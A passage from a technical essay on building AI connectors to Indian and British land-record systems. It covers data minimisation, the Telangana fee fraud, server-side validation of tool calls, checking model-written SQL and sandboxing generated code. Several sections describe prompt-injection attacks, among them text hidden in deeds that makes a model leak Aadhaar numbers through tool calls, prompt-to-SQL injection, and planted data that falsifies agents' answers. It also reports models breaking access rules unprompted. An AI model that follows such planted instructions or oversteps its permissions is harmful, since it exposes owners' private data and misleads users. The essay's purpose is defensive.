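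Not collecting the data is better still. *Request to withdraw mandatory requirement of Aadhaar and caste details* (2020), a letter from the Indian digital-rights group SFLC.in, urged Telangana to drop both requirements from its rules for updating non-agricultural property records. Haryana's order similarly states that the state's deeds do not need an Aadhaar number.

### Why masking the model's reply comes too late

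If the connector returns the whole deed, instructing the model never to repeat an Aadhaar number, or filtering its replies, doesn't keep the number private. The number still reaches the chat application and the company that runs the model, and either may log it. If the application displays the record beside the model's summary, which is otherwise good practice, the user sees the number there.

Prompt injection makes this worse. A sentence hidden in the deed could lead the model to put the Aadhaar number into its next tool call, perhaps as part of a web address, and the number would leave before the model had written a reply for the filter to check. Filters are also easy to evade, by accident or on purpose. One that looks for twelve digits in a row will miss a number spelled out in words or written in Kannada numerals. It is still worth having as a second check, for example to catch an Aadhaar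 number that a clerk has typed into the name field. The connector should run that check on the fields before passing them on.

### Searching by parcel and searching by name

The choice of search key matters as much as the choice of fields. Someone who looks up the owner of survey number 112/3 usually has some reason to care about that plot, whereas a search for everything Basappa owns produces a profile of his wealth. According to Prabhakara and Madhusudhana, Karnataka's portal lets people search documents by name, by property details such as the survey number, and by deed number. A connector does not have to offer all three.

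A language model makes name searches more powerful. Indian names can be spelled many ways in English, which frustrates a person filling in a search form, but a model can try a dozen spellings of a man's name and then do the same for his wife and brothers.

Registration offices usually issue deed numbers in order, so anyone who can search by number can step through the newest registrations. Deccan Herald reports that the Mangaluru victims had registered property within the previous six months. The gang may have preferred recent deeds because a person who has just sold land is likely to have money in the bank. A lookup tool should therefore require a village and a survey number, and reject ranges, wildcards and date filters.

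Name searches have legitimate uses. Heirs look for land that a parent never mentioned, and investigators look for benami property, which one person holds in another's name to hide the real owner. The Department of Land Resources' *Prevention / identification of benami / fraudulent transactions* (2017) promoted Aadhaar checks at registration to help identify benami property. These uses justify a separate tool for people who can document their reason, for example with a court order or a death certificate, but not a name search in a chatbot for the general public.

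### Twenty harmless lookups

Refusing to search by name does not fully prevent profiling. Suppose plot 112 in an invented village has twenty subdivisions, and a connector returns the owner, the owner's father, the area and any charge or court case for one parcel at a time. A user asks about 112/1, then 112/2, and so on to 112/20. Fifteen of the parcels belong to unrelated people. The other five are these:

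| Parcel | Owner | Area | Charge or dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112/3 | Basappa, son of Ningappa | 2 acres | Bank loan |
| 112/4 | Basappa, son of Ningappa | 1.5 acres | None |
| 112/9 | Savitri, daughter of Basappa | 1 acre | None |
| 112/14 | Mahesh, son of Basappa | 3 acres | Bank loan |
| 112/17 | Basappa and Shivappa, sons of Ningappa | 2 acres | Court case |

A buyer interested in any one of these parcels would have made the same request. Together, the answers identify three generations of a family and their 9.5 acres, of which 5 are under bank loans and 2 are in court. Only 2.5 acres are free of both, which helps a moneylender decide how hard to press the family. The user doesn't have to compare the answers, because the model will group them by family if asked.

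Six hundred lookups would do the same for a village of 600 parcels and produce the name index that the connector is designed not to provide. With a cap of twenty lookups a day, one account would need a month. Such caps only slow down a patient user, though they have other uses on a portal like Kaveri, which a flood of searches hit in 2025.

Returning less in each answer helps more. Without the fathers' names, nothing connects Savitri and Mahesh to Basappa, although a buyer may then be unable to tell which of two Basappas is selling. The last four Aadhaar digits would distinguish them, since there are 10,000 possible endings and two people with the same name in one village will almost never share one. But a connector should leave those digits out because, although they are too few for a bank withdrawal, they make it easy to link one person's parcels.

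The connector could also ask the user for the owner's name and only confirm whether it matches. A buyer knows who claims to be selling, but someone trawling through plot 112 learns nothing without a name to try. A user who is already looking for Basappa will still find the three parcels in his name with twenty queries, but will miss his children's land without guessing their names too. A strict comparison will reject honest sellers whose names the clerk spelled differently, while a loose one makes guessing easier.

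### What a buyer needs to see

The main objection to all this is that land registers are open for a good reason. In India the buyer carries much of the risk of a bad title, and someone who overlooks a mortgage or a lawsuit can lose their savings. In 2026 Karnataka piloted paperless registration. According to The Hans India's *Paperless property registration through Kaveri 2.0 now…*, owners in this system access their records through a login. The New Indian Express' *Paperless property registration system triggers concern in Karnataka* reports a complaint from a union of document writers that this makes it hard for lawyers to verify ownership before a sale. The union's members earn their living from paper deeds, but their worry is fair. Whether people should be able to search anonymously is a separate dispute.

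The objection supports openness about the land much more than openness about the people. Under the heading "Caveat Emptor", Prabhakara and Madhusudhana list six things a buyer must check. A lookup tool could answer all six with a short list of fields, provided the connector can also reach court and tax records:

| The buyer's check | Fields to return |
|---|---|
| Original owner | Name and share of the first recorded owner |
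| Government land | Yes or no |
| Property flow (the chain of transfers) | Date, type, deed number and parties of each transfer, down to the current owner |
| Encumbrance | Type of charge, who holds it, whether it is still in force |
| Litigation | Court, case number, any order blocking a sale |
| Tax liability | Whether tax is overdue, and how much |

Some states already publish part of this, including, according to ThePrint, information on bank loans and pending court cases. None of the six checks needs a fingerprint, an Aadhaar number, a signature or a home address. Whether they need the loan amount is more debatable, since a buyer has to know that the seller can pay off the loan, but the seller can get that figure from the bank.

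A short list cannot replace the deed entirely. A neighbour's right of way may appear only in a clause on the fourth page, and a bank will usually want a certified copy before it lends. The tool can return the deed number so that the buyer can order a masked copy from the portal, outside the chat. The drawback is that many people would like a chatbot to explain a long legal document like this to them. Some buyers will upload the copy to a general-purpose chatbot anyway, and then the only protection left is whatever masking the registry did before issuing it.

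## The registration-fee fraud on Telangana's land portals: trusting submitted values

A fraud that came to light in Telangana in January 2026 depended on what the state's land portals accepted, whereas the thefts in neighbouring Karnataka depended on what a portal gave out. According to police, people who ran online service centres collected the full registration fee from farmers, sent the government a fraction of it and gave the farmers receipts for the full sum. The portals still let the registrations through. The case involved no language model, but it is a fairly close analogy for AI connectors because a program outside the government's control supplied a number that the government's server should have calculated or checked.

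### What police allege and what an inquiry found

Telangana launched its Dharani portal in October 2020 and formally replaced it with Bhu Bharati in April 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *Telangana Dharani portal irregularities*. Farmers often register a sale through an operator at an internet shop or a Mee-Seva centre, one of the state's service counters, and pay the fee in cash. In January 2026 the tahsildar of Jangaon reported that ₹855,577 was missing from the fees for registrations on 24 December 2025. NewsMeter's *Bhu Bharathi land verification uncovers Rs. 8.55 lakh stamp duty fraud* (2026) describes forged receipts that showed full payment and misled officials during routine checks.

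On 16 January police announced 15 arrests and said nine more suspects were on the run. The Week's *15 held in Dharani Bhu Bharati land registration scam in Telangana* gives the police figures as 1,080 documents in two districts and a loss of ₹39 million (3.9 crore). The revenue department's preliminary estimate, in Deccan Chronicle's *Bhu Bharati E-Challan Scam*, was much larger, at ₹520 million over about 4,800 transactions. In one of these, a farmer paid ₹126,000, of which ₹1,261 reached the government.

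A government committee later found 1,109 of 4,858 transactions illegal and put the missing money at ₹39.5 million, according to The New Indian Express' *Dharani scam caused Rs 3.95 crore loss in two districts alone*. That total is close to the police figure and suggests that the department's estimate was far too high, but the headline limits the loss to two districts, and the department's figures for Yadadri Bhuvanagiri district alone imply a gap of about ₹49 million. Nobody seems to have publicly reconciled these numbers.

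There also seems to be no public report of a trial verdict. In March 2026 the state's High Court granted a service-centre worker anticipatory bail, which protects a suspect from being held on arrest. According to the complaint against him, only ₹40,053 of ₹478,388 in fees reached the government. In Telangana High Court's *Criminal Petition No.2090 of 2026* (2026), his lawyer denies any dishonesty and blames faults in the Bhu Bharati software. The judge granted bail because the allegations resembled those in an earlier case, for which the worker was already in custody when police registered this one. The judge did not rule on whether the software was at fault.

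Meanwhile, the revenue authorities sent farmers notices demanding the unpaid balance. South First's *Bhu Bharati portal scam snowballs, exposes deep-rooted cybercrime nexus in Telangana* (2026) reports that the farmers replied that they had already paid in full.

### From missing fees to altered ownership

A senior official told The New Indian Express that the portal no longer had the fault, according to its report *Rs 1 challans*. The government nevertheless extended a pilot audit of two districts to the other 31, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Dharani Scam*. Hindustan Times' Telugu edition reports that by July 2026 the auditors had reported security flaws in Dharani's design, and officials concluded that Bhu Bharati was also defective because it followed the same design.

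The government then asked the National Informatics Centre, the central agency that runs Bhu Bharati, to build an entirely new system. A special committee had 15 days to identify those responsible, according to Telangana Today's *Bhu Bharati portal faces scrutiny as Telangana orders security overhaul* (2026). On 17 July the cabinet ordered a further inquiry by a police-led team. The inquiry had no official deadline, according to Reddy's *Dharani Probes Pile Up, but No Action Yet* (2026). Another committee followed in September, according to the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026). Neither the special committee's findings nor a launch of the new system appears to have been announced.

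The investigation has since expanded to cover altered ownership records as well as payments, so the reported totals do not measure the fee fraud. Reddy reports that the audit counted more than 10,000 suspicious transactions. Andhrajyothy's *ధరణి అక్రమాలు భూభారతిలోనూ కొనసాగింపు?* (2026) reports that the state's Crime Investigation Department (CID) was examining 22,000 by 20 November.

### A number the server already had

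The state sets land values in advance, and the portal displays the amount due as soon as someone enters a survey number. ETV Bharat's *భూభారతి స్కామ్* (2026) says that a payment even one rupee short should be rejected automatically. About 4,800 underpaid transactions went through anyway, some with only 1 per cent of the fee paid. The government's computers could evidently calculate the correct fee, but the system accepted a different amount sent from the applicant's side.

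Hyderabad Mail's *Dharani probe flags possible backend tampering of challans* reports that officials suspect the design locked minor user charges but left stamp duty and registration charges open to change. If so, the developers knew how to protect a value but did not protect the larger charges.

Human checks also failed to stop the fraud. Deccan Chronicle reports that the deeds showed the sum received and that officials signed them anyway, through either negligence or collusion. A retired official told The New Indian Express that checking payments was never these officers' job, and that they examined only whether the parties could legally make the transaction. In either case, software should compare the sum received with the sum due, because it can do so for every deed.

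The remedy is for the server to calculate every value it can from its own records and never rely on a submitted version. For a registration fee, the server must also check with the bank how much money arrived, because any receipt comes from the applicant too.

### Why a model's number deserves no more trust

Web developers treat everything a browser sends as unverified, because the browser runs on the user's machine and the user can change what it sends. The values in a tool call are also unverified, even though the user did not write the call and it has passed through an AI company's software. They come from the user's message, from a document the model has read or from the model's guess. A user can tell a chatbot that the office has agreed to a fee of ₹1,200, and someone can plant the same claim in a deed.

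A model can also get the arithmetic wrong or apply last year's rate, so an honest user with genuine documents may submit the wrong fee. This would seldom happen with an ordinary web form that calculates the fee using the state's own code. A fee calculated by a model is therefore less trustworthy than one calculated in a browser. Forcing the model's output into a fixed format does not help, because that only guarantees that the fee is a number.

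A private firm's connector is as far outside government control as a service centre's computer. A good connector checks values before sending them, mainly to catch mistakes early, but the portal still has to check them again.

### One tool call, field by field

Suppose a connector offers a tool called `draft_sale`, which prepares an application to register a sale of farmland. The user will confirm the draft later on the portal. The model generates this call, in which every value is invented:

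```json
{
  "name": "draft_sale",
  "arguments": {
    "district_code": 17,
    "village_code": "600214",
    "survey_number": "112/3",
    "sale_price": 1500000,
    "applicant_id": "TG-48213",
    "fee_due": 1200
  }
}
```

The tool's schema defines only four typed parameters:

| Field | Type, range and format | Check against the state's records |
|---|---|---|
| `district_code` | Whole number from 1 to 33 | The district exists |
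| `village_code` | Exactly six digits | The village is in that district |
| `survey_number` | Digits, optionally a slash and more digits | The parcel exists in that village |
| `sale_price` | Whole number of rupees above zero | None, since the state has no record of the price yet |

The connector first checks the field names. The schema has no `applicant_id` or `fee_due`, so the connector refuses the call and names both fields in the error. The model can then try again without them. If the connector silently dropped the fields instead, the call could proceed, but the model might then tell the user that the fee is ₹1,200. Developers have to turn this check on, because JSON Schema, the format in which MCP tools describe their inputs, permits extra fields unless the schema sets `additionalProperties` to `false`.

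On the second attempt, the connector checks each value separately. It rejects both 34 and "17 or 18" as district codes. The survey number pattern accepts an actual survey number such as 1070/1, which appears in ETV Bharat's *ధరణి, భూభారతిల అవకతవకలపై సీఐడీ దర్యాప్తు ముమ్మరం!* (2026), and rejects a sentence.

The connector then looks the values up, because values that are valid separately can be wrong together. It can use the district code to check the village code. If the user named the district and the model guessed the village code, the guess may well belong to another district, and the call will fail.

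The applicant's identity comes from the login session, which the model cannot edit. If the tool accepted an `applicant_id`, anyone who could get the model to change it could apply in a neighbour's name.

The server calculates the fee. Hyderabad Mail explains that Telangana charges stamp duty on the government's valuation or the actual sale price, whichever is higher. Suppose the government values this parcel at ₹1,680,000 and the charges total 7.5 per cent. The valuation is higher than the declared price of ₹1,500,000, so the fee is 0.075 × 1,680,000 = ₹126,000. The application stays a draft until the bank confirms a ₹126,000 payment for it.

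Recomputation cannot correct inputs that only the parties know. A buyer who paid ₹3 million can still declare half of that, because the government's valuation only sets a minimum. The type of deed is another such input. Hyderabad Mail reports that investigators are checking whether someone recorded sales as family gifts or partitions, which carry only nominal charges. A `deed_type` field would accept "family gift" as a valid value. Limiting this tool to sales removes that choice from the model, but someone still has to read the deed to check its type.

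With a single free-text field, the same call might contain "register the sale of 112/3 in Rampur, reduced fee of 1,200 already approved". There is no range to check, and the software that processes the sentence, quite possibly another model, has to interpret "already approved". The typed version has no field for that claim. (Tools that let a model write whole database queries need further checks.) Free text is more useful earlier, for people who know their land as "the field behind the temple". A search tool can take that description and return a few parcels, and the typed call can then use the number of the one the user chooses.

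### A valid request for the wrong parcel

If the user meant 112/4 and the model wrote 112/3, every check in the table passes. The server then calculates the correct fee for the wrong land, and the bank confirms it. For a sale, the portal can compare the seller's name with the recorded owner. This will catch many of these mistakes, but not when the seller owns both plots, as Basappa did in the earlier example. His 112/3 had a bank loan on it and his 112/4 had none, so the mistake could cost the buyer a lot. The confirmation page should therefore show the area, any charges on the land and preferably a map, since the buyer may not remember the plot number but will probably know how big the field is.

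These checks also depend on the register being right. Andhrajyothy reports that investigators appear to have found that people created new sub-numbers, and with them ownership rights, on Bhoodan land, which donors gave for the landless. An invented sub-number has the correct format and passes the lookup once it is in the register.

Taking identity from the session has a similar limit. The CID is examining whether someone misused portal operators' logins to change records at night. If so, the sessions would have been valid even though someone other than the operator was using them.

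Portals should also verify an official's approval. ETV Bharat reports that the tahsildar's office in Kukatpally, in the Hyderabad area, found that Bhu Bharati had processed six land-use change applications without the tahsildar's permission or report. One had already led to an official order. How this happened is not yet public. A tool that files applications should have no `approved` field, and the portal should check for the officer's signed decision before it issues an order.

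## Asking land databases questions in plain language: checking generated queries and isolating code

A tool with typed parameters can answer only the questions its developer foresaw. A lookup by village and survey number, for example, cannot show which families in a district gained the most land over ten years. The alternative is to let the model write a database query or a short program and then run it. Researchers have tried this on two collections of land records, so there is direct evidence of its accuracy. The evidence on attacks comes from other kinds of database and applies to land records only by analogy.

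### Two experiments on land records

The Land Matrix Initiative, an independent monitoring project, records land deals of at least 200 hectares made since 2000. Programs can query its database through a REST interface, with filters in the web address, such as a minimum area of 1,000 hectares and a cancelled contract. They can also use a GraphQL interface, which takes structured queries written in GraphQL's own query language.

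Ait Kbir, Bourgoin and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptations of AI Models for Querying the LandMatrix Database in Natural Language*, tested whether language models could write these requests. The initiative's partners collected almost 60 questions from real users without technical training and wrote the correct request for each. Three models that anyone can download (Llama 3 8B, Mixtral 8x7B and Codestral 22B) then tried to do the same, with three kinds of help:

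- *Prompt engineering.* The model received the database's structure, the permitted values and a few example requests.
- *Retrieval.* Software chose examples whose questions resembled the user's.
- *Agents.* One model picked out the filters in the question, such as a country, and software looked up their permitted values. A second model wrote the request from these values and the retrieved examples.

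Codestral did best overall:

| Help given to Codestral | Valid REST requests | Valid GraphQL requests | Match with expected data, REST | Match with expected data, GraphQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt engineering | 2% | 69% | 2% | 48% |
| Retrieval | 29% | 56% | 56% | 30% |
| Agents | 52% | 77% | 66% | 51% |

The match is the number of records that both the model's and the expert's requests returned, divided by the number that either returned. If the expert's request returns ten deals and the model's returns eight of those plus two others, the match is 8/12, or 67 per cent.

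Ait Kbir and colleagues conclude that the best system achieves two-thirds of the expected results for REST and half for GraphQL. The REST figure presumably covers only requests that worked, since only 52 per cent did. If failed requests count as zero, the match is about 34 per cent for REST (0.52 × 0.66) and 39 per cent for GraphQL (0.77 × 0.51).

The models were better at choosing filters than at giving them the right values. In the best REST set-up, 88 per cent of the filters in valid requests were correct, but the score for their values was 59 per cent. One known difficulty was linking a country's name to its number in the database, and a model could make the same kind of mistake by guessing a village code.

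In *LLM-Powered Agents for Navigating Venice's Historical Cadastre*, Karch, Saydaliev and colleagues (2025) worked with two property surveys of Venice. Officials compiled the first in 1740 for a property tax and the second, which included maps, in 1808 under Napoleonic rule. The researchers built one system that wrote SQL and another that wrote Python.

The researchers wrote 100 questions about the 1740 survey for the SQL system, such as the total rent from a certain type of shop. A small open model, CodeS-7B, attempted each question four times, and a majority vote chose the query. The answers exactly matched the correct ones in 52 per cent of cases, or 79 per cent when the prompt included three worked examples. None of the queries caused an error message, so nothing warned the user when an answer was wrong. For instance, when asked how many owners received more than 100 ducats in rent, the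 system returned a list instead of a number.

The Python system handled questions that are awkward in SQL, such as whether rents depended on the distance to the nearest square. One model matched words in the question to the records, another planned the analysis and a third wrote the code. The software ran the code and returned any error message to the model for correction. The researchers ran the system three times on 140 such questions to see whether its answers agreed. Agreement suggested that an answer was right but did not guarantee it. When the researchers checked 79 answers that were the same in all three runs, 12 were wrong.

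Many of the mistakes came from old words. The system counted a *magazzeno* as a shop, although the word usually meant a storage space. It also searched for shops using the modern word, *negozio*, when the surveys use *bottega*. A model querying an Indian register would have similar trouble with local and outdated land terms.

The scores in both studies are now out of date. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026) reports results for newer models on three general tests of SQL writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 85 per cent of questions correctly on the easiest test and 54 per cent on one with larger, messier databases. On the hardest, which imitates business systems, GPT-5 scored highest, with 27 per cent. Those models already have successors. However good a model is at SQL, its query can still run without errors and answer the wrong question.

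### Free queries on HM Land Registry's open data

HM Land Registry publishes the prices of more than 20 million home sales made in England and Wales since 1995. Its server accepts queries in SPARQL, a language for linked data, which stores facts as connected statements instead of tables. MCPBundles' *HM Land Registry Price Paid MCP Server* has a tool that sends any SPARQL query the model writes, as well as fixed searches for addresses and sales. MCPBundles' *Land Registry Open Data MCP Server* has a similar tool and fixed searches of the UK House Price Index, which gives average prices by region.

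The second connector's description advertises the "full SPARQL 1.1 specification". This presumably refers only to the query language, because the full standard also includes commands for changing data and one that makes the server fetch data from another address. Anyone running a public SPARQL server has to prevent strangers from using these commands.

*Property Price Search MCP Server*, by joemclo, describes a connector that uses the same government server but writes the SPARQL itself. The model supplies a postcode, or a street and city, and can add limits on price, date and property type. The tool returns ten sales unless the model asks for more. The tool cannot calculate the average price in each town for each year. A model could fetch the sales page by page and do the arithmetic, but this would be slow and error-prone.

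A fixed tool can handle a database's quirks in its code. The registry stores addresses in capital letters and its search is case-sensitive, so a query for "London" finds nothing, and the model may report that there were no sales. joemclo's code converts the city and street to capitals. MCPBundles instead puts a warning about capitals in its notes for the model, so the model has to apply the rule correctly every time it writes a query.

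### Checking a query before it runs

Suppose a land officer may see the records of only one village, 600214. The officer asks a chatbot how many parcels larger than two acres have a bank loan on them, and the model writes this query for an invented database:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM parcels p
JOIN charges c ON c.parcel_id = p.parcel_id
WHERE p.area_acres > 2
  AND c.charge_type = 'bank loan'
  AND c.in_force;
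```

The connector should check the query in five steps before the database receives it.

1. *Parse it.* A parser turns the query's text into a tree that shows the role of each part. In this tree, `parcels` is a table and `'bank loan'` is just text to compare with a column. The connector refuses anything it cannot parse.
2. *Allow one statement.* The tree must contain a single `SELECT`, the SQL command for reading. The PostgreSQL connector described earlier failed because it accepted several statements at once.
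3. *Allow only listed tables and columns.* The connector collects every column in the tree, including those in conditions and joins. Functions need a list too, because some database functions can change settings or read files on the server.
4. *Add the user's row restriction.* The connector replaces each table with a smaller query that contains only the officer's village.
5. *Cap the rows and the running time.* The connector adds a row limit and tells the database to stop the query after, say, five seconds.

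Fei and Yang define the third step formally. A permission is a triple of table, column and operation, such as (`parcels`, `area_acres`, read). If Perm(*Q*) is the set of permissions that query *Q* needs and Π is the set that the user holds, the query may run only if Perm(*Q*) ⊆ Π, meaning that every permission it needs is one the user has. The officer's query needs to read two columns of `parcels` and three of `charges`, all of which are on the list. After the row restriction and the row limit, it looks like this:

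```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM (SELECT parcel_id, area_acres FROM parcels
      WHERE village_code = '600214') AS p
JOIN (SELECT parcel_id, charge_type, in_force FROM charges
      WHERE village_code = '600214') AS c
  ON c.parcel_id = p.parcel_id
WHERE p.area_acres > 2
  AND c.charge_type = 'bank loan'
  AND c.in_force
LIMIT 100;
```

The village code comes from the officer's login, not from the model. The connector should generate the final query from the parse tree instead of editing the model's original text. Parsers sometimes interpret unusual text differently from the database, and generating the query from the tree leaves less room for such differences.

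A row limit restricts only how many rows a query returns. This query returns a single number however many parcels the database has to read, so the time limit matters more. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with no way to cancel a running query. One request made it combine every row of a 13.8-million-row table with every row of another table of the same size, and the system stopped responding for 30 minutes.

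Now suppose the officer asks how many owners have an Aadhaar number beginning with 4:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM parcels
WHERE aadhaar_number LIKE '4%';
```

This query is a single statement that changes no data and returns only a count. The connector still refuses it at the third step, because `aadhaar_number` is not on the list. A check of only the result's columns would have let it through, and a series of such counts about one owner would reveal the Aadhaar number piece by piece.

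The officer's first query passes every check, but its answer may be wrong. A parcel with two bank loans appears twice in the joined table, so the query counts loans instead of parcels. The model should have written `COUNT(DISTINCT p.parcel_id)`. No permission check can catch this mistake, and most land officers cannot read SQL.

### Why searching for forbidden words fails

Refusing any query that contains a dangerous word such as `DROP`, `UPDATE` or `GRANT` is simpler, but it blocks legitimate questions. A "grant" can mean land that a government has given to someone, and "Grant" may be an owner's surname. A word search cannot distinguish these uses from the command that gives out permissions, whereas a parser can identify `'grant'` as a value because it is inside quotation marks.

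The search also lets harmful queries through. A query can copy every owner's name using only `SELECT`, which the filter has to allow. Functions can have side effects without containing any of the listed words, and a new version of the database may add more such functions. The faulty AWS connector had an incomplete list of this kind. A list of permitted items is safer, as it is for the fields of a deed, because anything new stays blocked until a developer adds it.

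Restrictions in a model's instructions are no substitute for checking the queries it generates. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) added such restrictions to a chatbot's instructions in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, and direct attacks bypassed them in all 30 attempts.

Hiding forbidden columns from the model can increase violations. When Fei and Yang removed them from the database description, GPT-5 mini's violation rate rose from 13 to 27 per cent. They also counted cases where the model should have refused but queried permitted columns instead. Such a query leaks nothing, but it answers a different question from the one the user asked. The model also used forbidden columns about twice as often when it had to guess their names as when it could see them. In a land database, a name such as `aadhaar_number` would be fairly easy to guess.

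### Attacks through the prompt

Pedro and colleagues introduced the term "prompt-to-SQL injection" for attacks in which someone's text leads a model to write a harmful database query. They built a test website for job advertisements, with a chatbot that used GPT-3.5 and Langchain, a popular toolkit for connecting models to other software. The chatbot's database account could read and change everything. They tried seven attacks, some typed into the chat and others hidden in records that the chatbot later read, and nearly all worked in every run. Most of the attacks also worked on all the other models that could run the chatbot reliably, although GPT-4 resisted the most complicated one.

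The researchers also tested defences on a bookshop website. Each stopped only some of the attacks:

| What the attack does | Equivalent in a land service | Defences that stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes or changes records on the user's request | A new owner's name in the register | A database account that can only read |
| Reads other people's records | A neighbour's loans | Adding row restrictions to the query; giving the model only the user's own data in advance |
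| Changes records through text hidden in the database | A buyer's question triggers a change to someone's contact details | A read-only account; a second model that inspects the results |
| Falsifies an answer through text hidden in the database | "No mortgage" on mortgaged land | A second model that inspects the results |

The falsified answer is the hardest to prevent because neither permissions nor query checks apply to it. Pedro and colleagues consider the second model only a partial defence because an attacker can deceive it too.

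Tests of commercial services in 2026 suggest that this is still true. Wang and colleagues used 350 prepared attacks to test six "data agents", systems in which a model queries databases and runs analyses. On Databricks, a commercial service, almost every attempt to hijack the agent failed. But when the researchers planted misleading evidence in the data, Databricks and Google's BigQuery each gave a figure close to the attacker's target in 80 to 88 per cent of tests.

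Better models help, but the checks are still needed. Even the most robust model in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon, resisted only 66 per cent of attacks when the attacker could make the maximum number of attempts. Small databases do not seem to be safer either. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) tested data leaks through models that query databases and found no consistent relation between a database's size and the expected number of attempts before an attack succeeded.

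Models also break access rules when nobody is attacking them. Fei and Yang tested models on ordinary questions from a collection of 21,502, each paired with a user's role and permissions. On the middle of their three tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 violated the rules in 8 per cent of cases, GPT-5 in 10 per cent, and Snowflake-R1-7B, a small model specialized in SQL, in 65 per cent. Training two open models on examples of proper refusals sharply reduced violations, but both then refused many questions they should have answered.

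Fei and Yang conclude that ordinary software has to enforce access rules. They still want models to learn those rules, because when a database blocks a forbidden query, the user gets no answer or explanation. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, likewise argue that the vulnerability usually lies in software that uses the model's output without checking it, rather than in the model itself.

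### A sandbox for generated code

Query checks cannot make a Python program safe. A program can open files, contact other computers and start further programs, and there are too many ways of doing each for a checker to recognize them all. A sandbox instead assumes that the code may do anything and limits what is within its reach. Suppose a planner asks whether parcels near a new highway have more charges on them. The connector could proceed as follows:

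1. It runs a checked query for the parcels' positions and charges, outside the sandbox.
2. It copies the result and a map of the highway into an empty temporary folder.
3. It starts the sandbox, where the model's program can see only that folder.
4. It collects a short answer from the program, then deletes the sandbox and everything in it.

The sandbox has no network connection, so the program cannot send the records elsewhere or attack the registry's other computers. It holds no credentials, because the connector has already fetched the data. The temporary folder prevents one user's files from reaching the next user. Time and memory limits stop a program from running forever or slowing the machine down for other users. In the Venice study, the model that wrote the code was instructed never to use `exit()`, which ends the program. A time limit applies even if the model ignores such an instruction.

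Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that isolation works. One of the systems they tested, DB-GPT, ran code in a Docker container, a common type of sandbox. Attacks affected the container in 11 per cent of 150 hijacking tests, but none got out of it. In each of the other three open-source systems, attacks reached the host computer, the network or files outside the permitted folder in between 3 and 9 per cent of tests. When the researchers changed DB-GPT's model, the success rate of code-injection attacks ranged from 16 per cent with GPT-5.2 to 68 per cent with DeepSeek-V3.2. An operator who switches to a cheaper model may therefore depend much more on the sandbox.

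A container shares the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw there could let code escape the container. A virtual machine runs its own operating system, which isolates the code more thoroughly but uses more resources.

Isolation also makes the system less flexible. The program cannot download a missing software library, and if it needs another table, the connector has to run another checked query and start again. This would be a small inconvenience for a project like the Venice study, which used three fixed datasets, but a bigger one for an analyst who doesn't know at the start which records will matter.

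### What the answer still reveals

A sandbox cannot identify which parts of the output it returns are confidential. If the planner's parcels came with their owners' names, the program could print the names. Error messages can also reveal confidential data, because they often quote the value that caused the error, and systems like the one in Venice return them to the model. The best protection is to leave names out of the temporary folder. Capping the length of the answer also helps, since a yes or a single number reveals far less than a page of text.

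A service that gives the public only village totals can still reveal the details of a single parcel. Suppose someone asks for the sum of all bank loans in a village and gets ₹8,400,000, then asks for the same sum without survey number 112/3 and gets ₹8,150,000. The loan on 112/3, which belongs to Basappa in the earlier example, is therefore ₹250,000. A rule that each total must cover at least ten parcels would not help, because both totals cover hundreds.

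Fei and Yang leave such inference out of their test. Their example is a user who is not allowed to see salaries but can calculate them from hourly wages and hours worked. Wang and colleagues found that gradual disclosure sometimes worked on commercial services too, because each query looked harmless. An operator can round the totals, but rounding to the nearest thousand would not have hidden this loan. Publishing one fixed total per village would hide it, but users could then no longer query that column freely.

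### Free queries or fixed tools

Some useful questions need free-form queries. The Venice researchers wanted to know which family had gained the most buildings between 1740 and 1808, which a lookup by address would not show. An auditor may want every deed on which the fee received was less than the fee due. Journalists and researchers often know what to ask only after seeing the first results, so developers can't build tools for those questions in advance.

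But free queries are sometimes unnecessary. A REST request to the Land Matrix is mostly a list of filters, but the best system still wrote nearly half of its requests incorrectly. A fixed tool could take the filters as typed parameters and assemble the web address itself, which would remove the syntax errors. Fixed tools can also cover common statistics, as the House Price Index searches do. An operator could record which free queries people make and turn the most frequent into fixed tools.

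The risk of allowing free-form queries depends largely on the data. HM Land Registry's sale prices are well suited to them. MCPBundles says the records contain prices, dates, addresses and property details, and doesn't mention owners' names. Anyone may use the records under an open licence without logging in, so a model that reads the whole dataset exposes nothing its user couldn't obtain anyway. The server still needs time limits and protection against changes to the data, and the answers can be wrong.

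A register is not open in this sense if people can only search it one parcel at a time, even without a login. Karnataka's deeds were available to portal users, but nobody had decided that the whole collection should be available for analysis. A free-query tool would allow such analysis, and a rule about permitted columns would not prevent it if those columns included owners' names. For such a register, free queries are better reserved for a few trained staff who work on a separate copy and can read the SQL well enough to notice when a query counts loans instead of parcels.

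## Third-party connectors to HM Land Registry: whose credentials the model uses

HM Land Registry lets anyone query its sale prices, so a connector to that data needs no login. Finding out who owns a house in England or Wales, or whether it has a mortgage, requires an account and a payment. Downloading whole datasets often requires a licence. When a language model makes a request that requires credentials, it may use those of the user, the user's employer or the company that runs the connector. The choice of credentials determines whom the registry can hold responsible and what a thief could do with a leaked credential. The evidence on the registry's rules and on what connector operators advertise is direct, but the evidence on attacks comes from a different kind of database.

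### What the registry gives away, licenses and sells

The levels below follow HM Land Registry's catalogue, *Use land and property data*, and its price list, *Information Services fees*.

| Level | Examples | What the user needs | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open data | Sale prices, house price index, approximate outlines of freehold plots | Nothing | Free |
| Licensed datasets | Property owned by UK and overseas companies | Account and licence | Free |
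| Licensed datasets | Leases, restrictive covenants | Account and licence | Depends on the licence |
| Licensed datasets | Boundaries of registered land (the National Polygon Service) | Account and licence | £20,000 a year plus VAT |
| Title documents | Title register (owner, mortgage, restrictions), title plan | Account | £7 each online |

Law firms can also connect their software to the Business Gateway to order copies and apply to change the register. Every connection requires a certificate issued by the registry, according to API Evangelist's *HM Land Registry*, a profile of the registry's programming interfaces.

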